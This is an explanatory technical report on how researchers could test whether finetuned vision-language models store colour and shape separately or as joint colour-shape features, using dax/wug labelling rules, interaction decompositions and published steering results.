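# Testing whether finetuned vision-language models represent colour, shape or joint categories as features

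## The question and the toy task

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and, in most current systems, produces text such as a caption, a label or an answer to a question. Finetuning is further training of such a model on a narrower task after its main training. People finetune these models to recognise categories that the main training did not cover, such as a plant disease or a fault in a circuit board, and usually judge the result by the share of new images that the model labels correctly.

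A high share of correct labels doesn't show what the model responds to. Members of a category tend to have several properties in common, and a model can reach the right label through one of them, through several that it represents separately, or through an internal state that represents their combination. Models that work in these different ways give the same labels while the properties occur together, and start to give different labels only when the properties are separated.

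The smallest task that can separate these possibilities uses objects that are either red or blue and either cubes or spheres. Each object is labelled with one of two nonsense words, "dax" or "wug". A researcher picks a rule that assigns the labels, finetunes a model on pictures that follow the rule, and then tests whether the model represents colour, shape, both separately, or a combination such as "red cube" as a feature in its own right. The dax and wug examples below are illustrations, not experimental results.

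Psychologists devised tasks of this kind long before machines could attempt them. *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology* (Epstein, 1982) recounts that Vygotsky and his colleagues showed people wooden blocks that varied in colour, shape, size and height and had a nonsense syllable on the underside. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin published *A Study of Thinking* in 1956, and their concept attainment task became standard. McGlynn's *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment* describes an array of cards that vary in attributes such as shape and colour. Participants had to find the rule behind a category. Bruner and his co-authors noted that adults dealt well with conjunctive categories, whose members must have both of two attributes, and badly with disjunctive ones, where either attribute is enough. These experimenters had only their participants' choices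 and remarks to go on, whereas a researcher studying a neural network can also look at every number it computes on the way to its answer.

### From picture to answer

Most current large vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, connected in sequence (*LRCP*, 2026).

The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels (Vo, *From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). It turns each patch into a list of numbers, or vector, and then revises each vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of red surface can come to reflect the cube around it. The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the openly released Qwen3-VL models, a small two-layer network also merges each block of two by two patches into one "visual token" (*Qwen3-VL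 Technical Report*, 2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the preceding Qwen generation, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

An image of 448 by 448 pixels has 784 patches of that size, which merge into 196 visual tokens. A cube that fills a ninth of the image covers about 22 of these tokens.

The language model then processes the visual tokens and the words of the question ("Is this a dax or a wug?") through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. At the end it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the image, the question and whatever it has already written. The toy task only compares whether "dax" or "wug" is the more probable answer.

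A red cube thus produces a separate activation for each token at each layer, and the researcher has to choose which to examine. An experiment by Zhi Zhang and co-workers, summarised in Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, offers some guidance. They blocked the connections that carry information between image tokens and question tokens and measured how much the model's answers deteriorated. Blocking the connections from image to question did the most harm in the early layers; the later layers seemed to work out the answer from image and question information that had already been combined. Trott warns that the result may not carry over to other models. If it does, a colour-shape feature could be in the visual tokens, the question tokens, or both, and a search in only one of these places could miss it.

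### What finetuning updates

Each finetuning example consists of a picture, a question and the correct word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to make the correct word more probable. The researcher decides which weights can change.

One option is to update all the weights. Another is to freeze most of the model and train only a part. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) notes that developers often freeze the ready-made components and train only the layers that join vision to language. The Qwen3-VL developers used both approaches during the main training. They first trained the merging network alone, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the weights on roughly a trillion more.

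Researchers usually finetune a model for a small task with an adapter, most often LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

The choice of which weights to train limits where a new feature can arise. If the vision encoder and the projector stay frozen, a picture of a red cube produces the same visual tokens before and after finetuning, so a new feature for red cubes can only appear inside the language model. If the encoder is free to change, the feature may appear there. Two laboratories could therefore finetune the same model on the same daxes and find different things without either making a mistake, if one trains an adapter in the language model and the other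 trains every weight.

### What researchers mean by a feature

In this report, an attribute is a property of an object, such as a cube's redness. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes in its activations.

The commonest way to make this precise treats a feature as a direction. An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. Write h(x) for the activation that input x produces and φ for a direction in the space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives the standard statement, known as the linear representation hypothesis: the projection φᵀh(x), a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, approximately measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activation can shift the model's behaviour accordingly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) builds whole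 activations out of such pieces, each feature contributing its direction multiplied by its strength for the input in question:

h(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

On this view, a model with a "red" feature has a direction along which red things score high and blue things score low, whatever their shape.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a further demand, that training must have made the model use the direction in producing its predictions. That is a stricter notion. A direction along which red and blue objects differ might exist as a by-product of how the encoder treats light, with nothing downstream depending on it. It is more convenient to let "feature" cover any property that the activations encode and to treat use as a separate matter, since the two can come apart. (The word has other technical senses too, from single neurons to parts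 of circuits, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists, and the choice among them can affect what a researcher finds.)

A joint feature responds to a colour-shape pair beyond the sum of its responses to the colour and to the shape. For example, a direction that scores 1 for red cubes and 0 for red spheres, blue cubes and blue spheres is a joint feature. A direction that scores 2 for red cubes and 1 for other red objects and other cubes is not, because its score for red cubes is just the sum of its scores for red and for cube.

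### Two ways to store a red cube

The contrast between separate and joint storage goes back at least to 1989, when Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare ways neurons might encode objects. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, reuses his examples to clear up some confusions about artificial networks. Two of Thorpe's codes matter most here.

A local code has one unit for each colour-shape pair. It comes from a broader idea, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines as one computing element for each entity. A compositional code, which Thorpe called "semi-local", has units for colours and units for shapes, and an object activates one of each. For the toy task, the two codes look like this, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

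| Object | Local code: red cube, red sphere, blue cube, blue sphere | Compositional code: red, blue, cube, sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Red sphere | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Blue cube | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Blue sphere | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

Both codes identify every object without error, so a model's accuracy in telling objects apart cannot show which code it has. The number of units cannot show this either, because both codes use four. In larger grids, a local code needs more units than a compositional one. For example, four colours and four shapes take 16 units in a local code and eight in a compositional code.

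The two codes differ in how easily a later layer can read out a given category. A weighted sum over the local code can pick out any set of objects. Olah gives the example of a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles, which a weighted sum over the compositional code cannot produce. The advantage of the compositional code is that a "red" unit trained only on cubes and spheres also works for red cones.

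Olah also points out that a simple classifier trained on the activations can detect a property for which the network has no feature. In the local code, the sum of the red-cube and red-sphere units detects red things perfectly, so a classifier trained to look for "red" will succeed even though the code has no red feature. Likewise, in the compositional code, the red and cube units sum to 2 for red cubes and at most 1 for everything else, so a classifier with a threshold of 1.5 detects red cubes perfectly even though the network has no unit for them.

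Thorpe's examples use neurons that are either on or off, whereas activations in a vision-language model take continuous values, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Another of Thorpe's codes is closer to a real network because it uses several neurons for each colour or shape. In Olah's reading, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. The features are then directions across neurons, and the network is still compositional. This is why the search in real models is for directions rather than a single neuron for each feature. A further code represents all the pairs with only four neurons, since four binary digits can write 16 numbers. It stores pairs, like the local code, but a weighted sum of its neurons can no longer recover most colours and shapes.

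### Five labelling rules

Two labels can be assigned to four cells in 16 ways. Two of these give every object the same label and are useless. The other 14 fall into four families: two follow colour alone, two follow shape alone, eight give one cell a different label from the other three, and two give diagonally opposite cells the same label. A fifth arrangement leaves some cells out of training. The table gives one example of each, with the best score a model could get from colour alone or shape alone, assuming equal numbers of test pictures in each labelled cell.

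| Rule | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere | Best score from colour alone | Best score from shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | dax | dax | wug | wug | 100% | 50% |
| Shape only | dax | wug | dax | wug | 50% | 100% |
| Both required (AND) | dax | wug | wug | wug | 75% | 75% |
| Exactly one of the two (XOR) | wug | dax | dax | wug | 50% | 50% |
| Two opposite cells | dax | not shown | not shown | wug | 100% | 100% |

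**Colour only.** A perfect score shows that the answer depends on colour, because a model that used shape instead would be right half the time. The finetuned model may still encode shape as clearly as before, but not use it to pick a label. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses a colour feature or joint categories, because a network with four units, one for each colour-shape pair, can map red cubes and red spheres to "dax" separately. Finetuning on red cubes, blue cubes and spheres of one colour, then testing on spheres of the other colour, would detect this.

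**Shape only.** The logic is the same with the attributes swapped, but the two rules may not be equally easy to learn. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, taught models made-up names for objects and then altered the objects step by step. Both models and people were less likely to extend a name to an object when its shape had changed than when its texture or other surface properties had. A model may therefore already be biased towards shape before finetuning, and a researcher who tested only the shape rule could mistake this bias for an effect of the finetuning.

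**Both required.** Here a dax must be both red and a cube, which makes "dax" a conjunctive category. A perfect score rules out a model that uses colour alone or shape alone, since the first would call red spheres daxes and the second would do the same with blue cubes. It doesn't show that the model has a feature for red cubes, so this rule is a weaker test for joint categories than it looks. If an object gets one point for being red and one for being a cube, a red cube scores 2, a red sphere and a blue cube score 1 each, and a blue sphere scores 0. A cut-off at 1.5 then labels every object correctly. The model needs only separate colour and shape features and a fairly strong initial preference for "wug", because choosing the more probable of two words amounts to applying a cut-off.

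The eight labellings in this family include disjunctive ones, such as "red or a cube". This category excludes only blue spheres, so it is "blue and a sphere" with the labels swapped, and the same addition of points works for it.

**Exactly one of the two.** Under the XOR rule a dax is red or a cube but not both. Colour by itself is now worthless as a guide, and so is shape. Adding them up does not help either, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Suppose the model's preference for "dax" over "wug" were a colour part plus a shape part. Then

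(red + sphere) + (blue + cube) = (red + cube) + (blue + sphere)

since both sides contain the same four parts. The rule requires both brackets on the left to lie above the cut-off and both on the right to lie below it, so that the left side would have to be larger than the right. A perfect score thus proves that somewhere between the picture and the answer the model combines colour and shape in a way that goes beyond addition.

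It does not show where the model does so, or in what form. The pair might have its own units early on, as in the local code. Or the model might keep colour and shape apart through most of its layers and combine them just before it answers, which is possible because the layers of neural networks include steps that are not simple sums. The last layer is a particularly poor place to look, because the model computes its preference between the two words there as a weighted sum, apart from a rescaling step. Any model that obeys the XOR rule must therefore have a direction there that separates daxes from wugs, and that direction may encode only the word the model is about to output.

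The XOR rule has the most established history in psychology. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that varied in three attributes with two values each, and divided them into two groups of four. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) explain in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* that the 70 ways to do this reduce to six types if it doesn't matter which physical attribute plays which role. In Type I, a single attribute determines the group, as in the colour and shape rules. Type II puts black squares and white triangles in one group, and white squares and black triangles in the other. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes this rule as exclusive-or. People learned Type I fastest and Type II next. The types that involve all three attributes took longer, although models of learning based only on similarity between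 objects had predicted that some of them would be easier than Type II.

The accepted explanation is that people can attend to colour and shape and ignore size. Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this with 288 students and patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to separate. With these patches, Type II produced more errors than Types III, IV and V, though the difference from Type V was not statistically significant. How easy a learner finds the XOR rule seems to depend on whether it can already handle the attributes separately. Colour and shape are a textbook case of separable attributes for people, but whether they are separable for a vision-language model is an open question, and the model's learning speed on the XOR rule would be indirect evidence at best.

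**Two opposite cells.** The researcher shows the model red cubes, all called dax, and blue spheres, all called wug, and nothing else. A perfect score on new red cubes and blue spheres proves only that the model responds to something in which they differ. The interesting part is what it does with the two combinations that it has never had a label for:

| What "dax" has come to mean | Red sphere | Blue cube |
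|---|---|---|
| Red | dax | wug |
| A cube | wug | dax |
| Red and a cube | wug | wug |
| Red or a cube | dax | dax |

None of these answers is wrong, because the training pictures support all four equally. This arrangement measures which of several adequate solutions training tends to find, and the result differs among models. It is also the closest to conditions outside the laboratory, where attributes usually occur together and nobody has checked for this.

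Quine raised this difficulty in 1960, arguing that a learner could in theory attach any number of meanings to a new word such as "gavagai". *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) turns the point into a benchmark for vision models. The positive example and the test pictures stay fixed, and only the negative examples determine whether shape, texture or pattern defines the concept. Varying the negative examples works here too. Adding red spheres labelled wug to the training pictures rules out "red" and "red or a cube". That leaves "a cube" and "red and a cube", and only a label for blue cubes can decide between them. The synthetic part of the benchmark assumes that a single attribute defines each concept, so it does not cover the AND and XOR rules.

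### Three questions in one

People discussing such tasks easily confuse three questions. The first is which attributes the label depends on. The researcher's rule determines this, so the table of labels is enough to answer it. The second is the causal question of which attributes the model uses. A researcher can test this by changing the colour, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model's answer changes. The third is how the model stores the attributes in its activations. In principle, this question has an answer even for attributes that don't influence the label.

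The answers to these questions can differ. Under the AND rule, the label depends on both attributes, but a model with 75 per cent accuracy may use only one of them or neither. If each cell has the same number of examples, a model that always answers "wug" also scores 75 per cent. Under the colour rule, a model may use only colour even though it stores colour-shape pairs. Two models with perfect scores under the AND rule can use the same attributes, although one adds separate scores for colour and shape and the other has a dedicated red-cube direction. Distinguishing these two models requires both examining their activations and intervening on them, because they give the same answers on all four cells.

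Behavioural tests can at least answer the question about use, and gradual changes answer it better than all-or-nothing ones. Tür and colleagues altered pictures in 11 ways, including a colour filter that grew stronger and an outline that became more deformed, with up to 20 steps for each. They asked models and people to rate on a seven-point scale whether the original name could still apply. The models extended names to pictures that people rejected. A dax experiment could similarly turn a red cube gradually blue, or gradually round, and record the probability of "dax" at each step.

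### Three colours and three shapes

Under the XOR rule, the two-by-two grid cannot distinguish a feature for particular colour-shape pairs from a feature for the upcoming answer. Once the separate contributions of colour and shape are removed, the only remaining pattern of differences among the four cells separates red cubes and blue spheres from red spheres and blue cubes, which is the same division the XOR label makes.

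A three-by-three grid gives more room. Add green, cones and a third label, "fep", and arrange the labels so that each occurs exactly once in every row and every column:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | dax | wug | fep |
| Sphere | wug | fep | dax |
| Cone | fep | dax | wug |

Mathematicians call this a Latin square. No two daxes share a colour or a shape. Red objects are equally often daxes, wugs and feps, and so are cubes, so guessing the label from colour or shape alone is right one time in three, which is chance.

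A model that scores each label by adding a colour part and a shape part, then chooses the label with the highest score, also cannot label every cell correctly. The three dax cells together contain every colour once and every shape once, and so do the three wug cells. The "dax" score minus the "wug" score must therefore have the same total over the dax cells as over the wug cells. Perfect labelling would require the first total to be positive and the second negative.

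After the separate contributions of colour and shape are removed, the nine cells can still differ in four independent ways, and the three labels account for only two of them. If a model's activations also differ in the other two ways, the model is storing more about the pairs than the label requires; otherwise, it may be storing only the label. The larger grid also permits a test on a held-out combination, a colour-shape pair excluded from training. The other eight cells are enough to determine the pattern, so a model that had learned it could label the ninth, while one that had only memorised the eight pairs would have no basis for doing so. Under the XOR rule, holding out one of the four cells leaves three that fit both XOR and a rule that gives one cell a different label from the other three.

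### Controls

Each of these inferences assumes that colour and shape are the only things that could guide the model. Making that true takes some care.

Nonsense labels keep the model from drawing on what it already associates with a word. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) uses simple synthetic shapes with arbitrary tokens as names, on the reasoning that pretraining cannot have taught the pairing, and also tests the same images with their ordinary names. The comparison separates a failure to see the shape from a failure to learn the new word. But cubes and spheres already have names, which may interfere with learning new ones. Tür and colleagues gave nonsense names to 30 familiar things (a chair became a "blomwich"), as well as to hybrids and invented objects, and all five of their models used the new names least for the familiar things. They taught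 the names through examples in the prompt, without finetuning, and finetuning may well overcome the resistance. If a model is slow to start using "dax", it would still be wise to check whether it is saying "cube" instead before drawing conclusions.

Swapping the word assignments between training runs controls for any remaining associations. "Dax" and "wug" have appeared in so many experiments on children's language that a model trained on the web has probably seen both. If "dax" means red in half of the runs and blue in the other half, any existing link between the word and a colour cancels out. The roles of the attributes can be balanced in the same way, as Nosofsky and Palmeri did across participants for the places of hue, brightness and saturation in the rule. The words should also split into equal numbers of tokens, or their probabilities are hard to compare.

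The pictures need to vary in every attribute that should not matter, such as size, position and lighting. If all the objects have the same width, for example, a model could tell shape from the amount of red or blue, because a sphere's outline covers only 79 per cent of the square that a head-on cube fills. Random sizes remove this clue, random positions remove any clue from placement, and varied lighting prevents the model from identifying "red" with one exact shade. *Blocks as Probes* (Fu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) varies the viewpoint on a large scale, with 9,504 rendered objects, each made from two simple blocks and shown from 20 random viewpoints, for 190,080 pictures in all. It defines categories by rules such as having a red cube as the larger block. Rendering has an advantage over image generators because the researcher sets each attribute directly. When Tür and colleagues checked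 100 of their more elaborate generated alterations by hand, they found 18 per cent unusable.

The number of pictures in each cell also matters, particularly under the AND rule. With equal cells, only a quarter of the pictures show daxes, so a model can score well by always answering "wug". Researchers can prevent this by making half of the pictures red cubes and splitting the rest equally among the other three cells. But this raises the score of a model that uses only colour from 75 to 83 per cent, because the red spheres it mislabels are now rarer. Reporting accuracy separately for each cell avoids the problem.

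Training is partly random. A number called the seed fixes the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter. Where several solutions fit the data equally well, as with two opposite cells, one seed may produce a model that relies on colour and another a model that relies on shape. We therefore cannot tell from a single run whether the method tends to produce a result or produced it by chance. Single runs are still common. For example, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), a study of models that attribute properties to objects that lack them, finetunes three model families with LoRA and uses one seed throughout.

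The last control is the same model before finetuning. It first tests whether the model can identify colours and shapes at all. Fu and colleagues asked untuned models for the colour and shape of the larger block in each picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 99.5 and 95.9 per cent right, while LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, got 40.6 and 55.7. Both have long since had successors, but a model may still fail a labelling rule because it cannot identify the colours, and such a failure reveals nothing about how it combines colour with shape. The untuned model is also the baseline for anything found inside the finetuned one. A red-cube direction in a model that has learned to output "dax" means little until someone has looked for the same direction in the untuned model. *Analyzing Finetuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) builds its method on this comparison. It matches the concepts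 in an original model with those in its finetuned copy and expresses the change as a vector that can be added to the original's activations.

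## The view that colour and shape stay separate

A model that already recognises red things and cubes has little to learn under the AND rule. On one view of finetuning, its features for red and for cube stay the same, and it learns only to add them up when it chooses between "dax" and "wug". If colour and shape are both present in the activation from which a late layer computes the answer, a change as small as a rank-1 adapter is enough in principle. The adapter's A matrix measures how far the activation lies along a direction that combines red and cube, and its B matrix pushes the output towards "dax" in proportion.

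Two further reasons to expect separate storage are that a compositional code needs fewer features and can handle new combinations of colour and shape. Researchers still need to measure whether a given model stores them separately.

### Splitting an activation into parts

The measurement needs a way to say how much of an activation belongs to the pair, over and above the colour and the shape. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, borrow one from statistics:

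average activation for a pair = overall mean + colour part + shape part + interaction term

The researcher shows the model many pictures from each cell of the grid, records the activation at one chosen layer and token, and averages the activations within each cell. The four averages are RC (red cube), RS (red sphere), BC (blue cube) and BS (blue sphere). Each average is a vector. The same arithmetic applies to every entry, so the last column below shows it for one made-up entry, whose values in the four averages are 9, 5, 4 and 2.

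| Part | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | (RC + RS + BC + BS) / 4 | 5 |
| Colour part for red | (RC + RS − BC − BS) / 4 | 2 |
| Shape part for cube | (RC − RS + BC − BS) / 4 | 1.5 |
| Interaction term for red cube | (RC − RS − BC + BS) / 4 | 0.5 |

The parts for blue and sphere are the parts for red and cube with their signs reversed. The interaction term is the same for blue spheres as for red cubes, and has the opposite sign for red spheres and blue cubes. Adding the parts gives back the averages: 5 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 9 for red cubes, and 5 + 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 5 for red spheres.

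A code is additive when its interaction term is zero. This happens exactly when RC − RS = BC − BS, so that changing a sphere to a cube moves the activation by the same vector whether the object is red or blue. The four averages then form the corners of a parallelogram. Trager and colleagues note that this is the condition behind the old word analogies, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman".

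In a larger grid, the colour part for green is the average of all the green cells minus the overall mean. The interaction term for each cell is what remains after subtracting the overall mean, the colour part and the shape part. A grid of six colours and six shapes allows five independent differences among colours, five among shapes and 25 among interaction terms, so most of the ways its 36 cells can differ are specific to the pairing of colour and shape.

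Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that these averages give the closest additive approximation, measured by total squared distance, so no other choice of colour and shape parts would leave a smaller remainder. The proof allows cells to have unequal weights, but only if each cell's weight is a colour weight times a shape weight. A training set in which half of the pictures are red cubes and the other three cells share the rest equally doesn't meet this condition. The researcher should therefore average within cells first and then give the cells equal weight.

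The estimated interaction term will never be exactly zero, because pictures vary within a cell. If one number in the activation has a standard deviation of σ within each cell, and each cell has n pictures, its estimated interaction term has a standard error of σ/(2√n), or σ/18 with 81 pictures per cell. Small errors in several thousand numbers can add up to a vector of noticeable length, so a measured interaction term means little until the researcher compares it with what chance alone would produce.

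### Why AND needs no joint feature and XOR does

The AND rule needs only the point count from the toy task. With red and cube coded as 1, and blue and sphere as 0, the score red + cube − 1.5 is above zero only for red cubes. The same method works for real activations if the code is additive. A red cube's activation is then m + c + s, where m is the overall mean, c is the colour part for red and s is the shape part for cube; blue and sphere contribute −c and −s. If a later layer takes a weighted sum with weights w, red cubes score 2w·s higher than red spheres and 2w·c higher than blue cubes. When both differences are positive, red cubes score highest and a cut-off can separate them from the rest. Suitable weights exist unless one of the parts is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. A model with usable colour and shape features can therefore learn any AND category without a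 feature for the combination.

If the code is additive, no weighted sum of the activations can compute the XOR rule. The colour and shape parts cancel, so RC + BS and RS + BC both equal 2m, and the algebra from the toy task applies again. If the code is not additive, the total scores of the two opposite pairs differ by exactly four times the score of the interaction term, so that term is the only part of the averages from which a linear readout can get the XOR label.

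A model with separate colour and shape features can obey the XOR rule with a very small non-linear step. It needs only one unit, which outputs red + cube − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 for red cubes and 0 for everything else, so red + cube minus twice its output equals 1 for red spheres and blue cubes and 0 for the others. Because this unit detects a combination of colour and shape, the view that the two stay separate can only mean, for XOR categories, that they stay separate until late in the computation.

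For AND categories, the view predicts behaviour that can be tested without access to the activations. If the model's preference for "dax" is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, it must be weaker for an object that lacks both attributes than for one that lacks only one. Suppose the log-odds of "dax" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "wug") are 2 for red cubes, and each missing attribute lowers them by 4. Then the probability of "dax" is 88 per cent for red cubes, 12 per cent for red spheres and for blue cubes, and about 0.2 per cent for blue spheres. A model whose answer depended only on a red-cube detector would give the other three kinds of object the same probability. The comparison has to use log-odds because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent, which would make colour and shape appear to interact even in an additive model.

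### Additive structure in image-text embeddings

Much of the evidence for additive codes comes from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns a whole image or caption into a vector, called its embedding, and CLIP is trained to give the embeddings of matching images and captions a high similarity score. In 2023, Trager and colleagues split the embeddings of captions such as "an image of a [attribute] [object]" into an attribute part and an object part, which they called "ideal words", and discarded the interaction term. They then used the sums of these parts to label images. For the MIT-States dataset, 360 ideal words replaced 28,175 caption embeddings, one for each attribute-object pair.

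Discarding everything specific to the pair did not greatly reduce accuracy, which suggests that the interaction term mattered little. The share of pairs correct rose from 7.7 to 11.5 per cent on MIT-States and fell from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent on UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes. All of these scores are low, so the test is rough.

The exception, "green house", is more instructive than the averages. When an image generator received the caption "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green". When it received the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" instead, it produced pictures of green-coloured houses. The additive approximation had removed the interaction term, which carried the phrase's special meaning.

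These are embeddings of text, where "green" and "house" are separate tokens, which alone may explain some of the additivity. Trager and colleagues (2024) note that even a transformer (the type of network behind these models) with random weights produces roughly additive embeddings when each attribute has its own token. In a picture, the same patches carry both colour and shape, so separate tokens can't explain additivity in image embeddings.

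They also trained small transformers to predict one number from two others, each between 1 and 10. In one version, the prediction depended on two separate attributes that did not correspond to the two input tokens, and the additive structure was missing at first but emerged during training. In another version, the task had no separate attributes, and training destroyed the initial additive structure. Whether a model has an additive code therefore depends on the task and is not fixed by the architecture. Finetuning on an XOR rule may remove the additive code, at least near the output.

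Additivity has a probabilistic explanation. Models like CLIP exponentiate similarity scores to get probabilities, so multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding scores. Trager and colleagues (2023) show that, provided the image embeddings extend in every direction of the space, the caption embeddings are additive exactly when the model treats the attributes as independent for any given image. This means that, for a given image, the probability the model assigns to a colour doesn't depend on the shape it is paired with. This is plausible for a red cube but less so for a green house.

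Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study image embeddings. Earlier work had mostly looked for conditions that are sufficient for a model to recognise new combinations, whereas they ask which conditions are necessary. They consider linear readouts, one for each attribute, trained on some combinations and tested on all of them. In the two-by-two grid, a colour readout and a shape readout are trained on any three of the four cells. Both must work on the fourth cell, and the predicted probabilities must be the same whichever three cells were used. Under standard training, this is possible only if the embeddings of the four cells are additive and the colour and shape differences are at right angles, which makes the parallelogram a rectangle.

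Additivity helps because it gives the held-out blue sphere the embedding RS + BC − RC. If a colour readout scores both kinds of red object at 1 and blue cubes at −1, it must score blue spheres at 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and so classify them as blue. The right angle between the colour and shape directions matters because the readout's training data include blue only on cubes. If the directions overlapped, the readout could treat part of the shape difference as colour.

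Real models meet the conditions only in part. Across three families of image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, Uselis and colleagues found "partial" linear factorisation with nearly orthogonal parts, and the models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations. They acknowledge that requiring identical predictions for every choice of training cells is an idealisation. An encoder could therefore generalise well in practice and still have an interaction term. The theorem also covers only linear readouts. In the toy task, a language model with many non-linear layers processes the visual tokens, and it could work with features that are less cleanly factorised.

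Not every finding of "linear structure" supports the view, because an activation can be a sum of features without being a sum of a colour part and a shape part. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, approximated the embeddings of four models as sums of a few directions from a learned set of 4,096. That result is compatible with separate colour and shape features, but equally with one direction representing red cubes.

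### Thirty-six coloured shapes in three models

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, come closest to testing the view on the kind of model the toy task needs. They examined the visual tokens that pass from the projector into the language model in three open models: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each picture becomes 256 tokens, and each token is a vector of 3,584 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model.

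Their grid had six colours and six flat shapes (square, triangle, circle, pentagon, star and heart). They drew each of the 36 coloured shapes alone on a white background in 81 positions, giving 2,916 pictures. For each colour-shape pair, they averaged the relevant tokens, subtracted the overall mean and scaled the result to length 1. In the terms used above, this "concept vector" is the colour part plus the shape part plus the interaction term.

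They compared these averages with two alternatives. For the first, they trained a classifier to detect each pair in scenes with many shapes and used the direction it learned. For the second, they took the 36 classifier directions and kept only the ten main dimensions along which they differed. An additive code for a grid of this size can fill at most ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape, so this step pushes the vectors towards additivity.

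Among the 36 vectors, pairs that share a colour or a shape are more similar than pairs that share neither, and the similarity depends on whether they share an attribute, not on which colour or shape it is. Similarity scores for same-colour pairs, same-shape pairs and pairs that share neither have separate distributions. Savietto and colleagues report this for all three models and every extraction method, and conclude that colour and shape vary along independent axes.

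A pattern like this rules out a purely local code, with one unit for each pair, but it doesn't show that the interaction term is small. The table illustrates this with a constructed calculation of the cosine similarity of two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) as the interaction term grows. The calculation assumes that the six colours are equally different from one another, as are the shapes, that the colour and shape parts are equally large, and that the different parts are at right angles.

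| Share of the variance that is specific to the pair | Pairs sharing one attribute | Pairs sharing neither |
|---|---|---|
| None (additive code) | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| One tenth | 0.34 | −0.18 |
| One third | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Five sevenths (local code) | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The groups would be easy to tell apart even if a third of the variance were specific to the colour-shape pair, so the size of the interaction term has to come from the decomposition.

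### Changing the colour that a model reports

The same team used an intervention called steering to test whether the vectors affect the model's output. For every visual token, they measured its component along the source concept's vector, removed that component and added the same amount along the target concept's vector. When they changed "red" to "blue" in this way for an image of a red rose, Qwen described a blue flower.

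The colour test used vectors for the six colours, extracted from synthetic pictures, and applied them to 60 photographs, ten per colour. Each photograph had the other five colours as targets, making 300 attempts in total. The pair test used synthetic scenes with several objects and steered the model from one coloured shape to another. An attempt counted as a success only if the model reported the target, stopped reporting the source and still reported a third object correctly. A preliminary test tried to change the reported shape of objects in photographs.

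| Test and type of vector | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, classifier | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, classifier with fewer dimensions | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour, average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Pair, classifier | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Pair, classifier with fewer dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Pair, average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Shape, classifier | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
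| Shape, classifier with fewer dimensions | 9.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Shape, average | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

The colour result is the best evidence for a reusable feature. The vectors came from flat shapes in a single shade of each colour, yet they changed the reported colour of real objects of many shapes under ordinary lighting. If the models stored red only as part of "red square", "red circle" and so on, it is hard to see why a vector from those shapes would change the reported colour of a rose.

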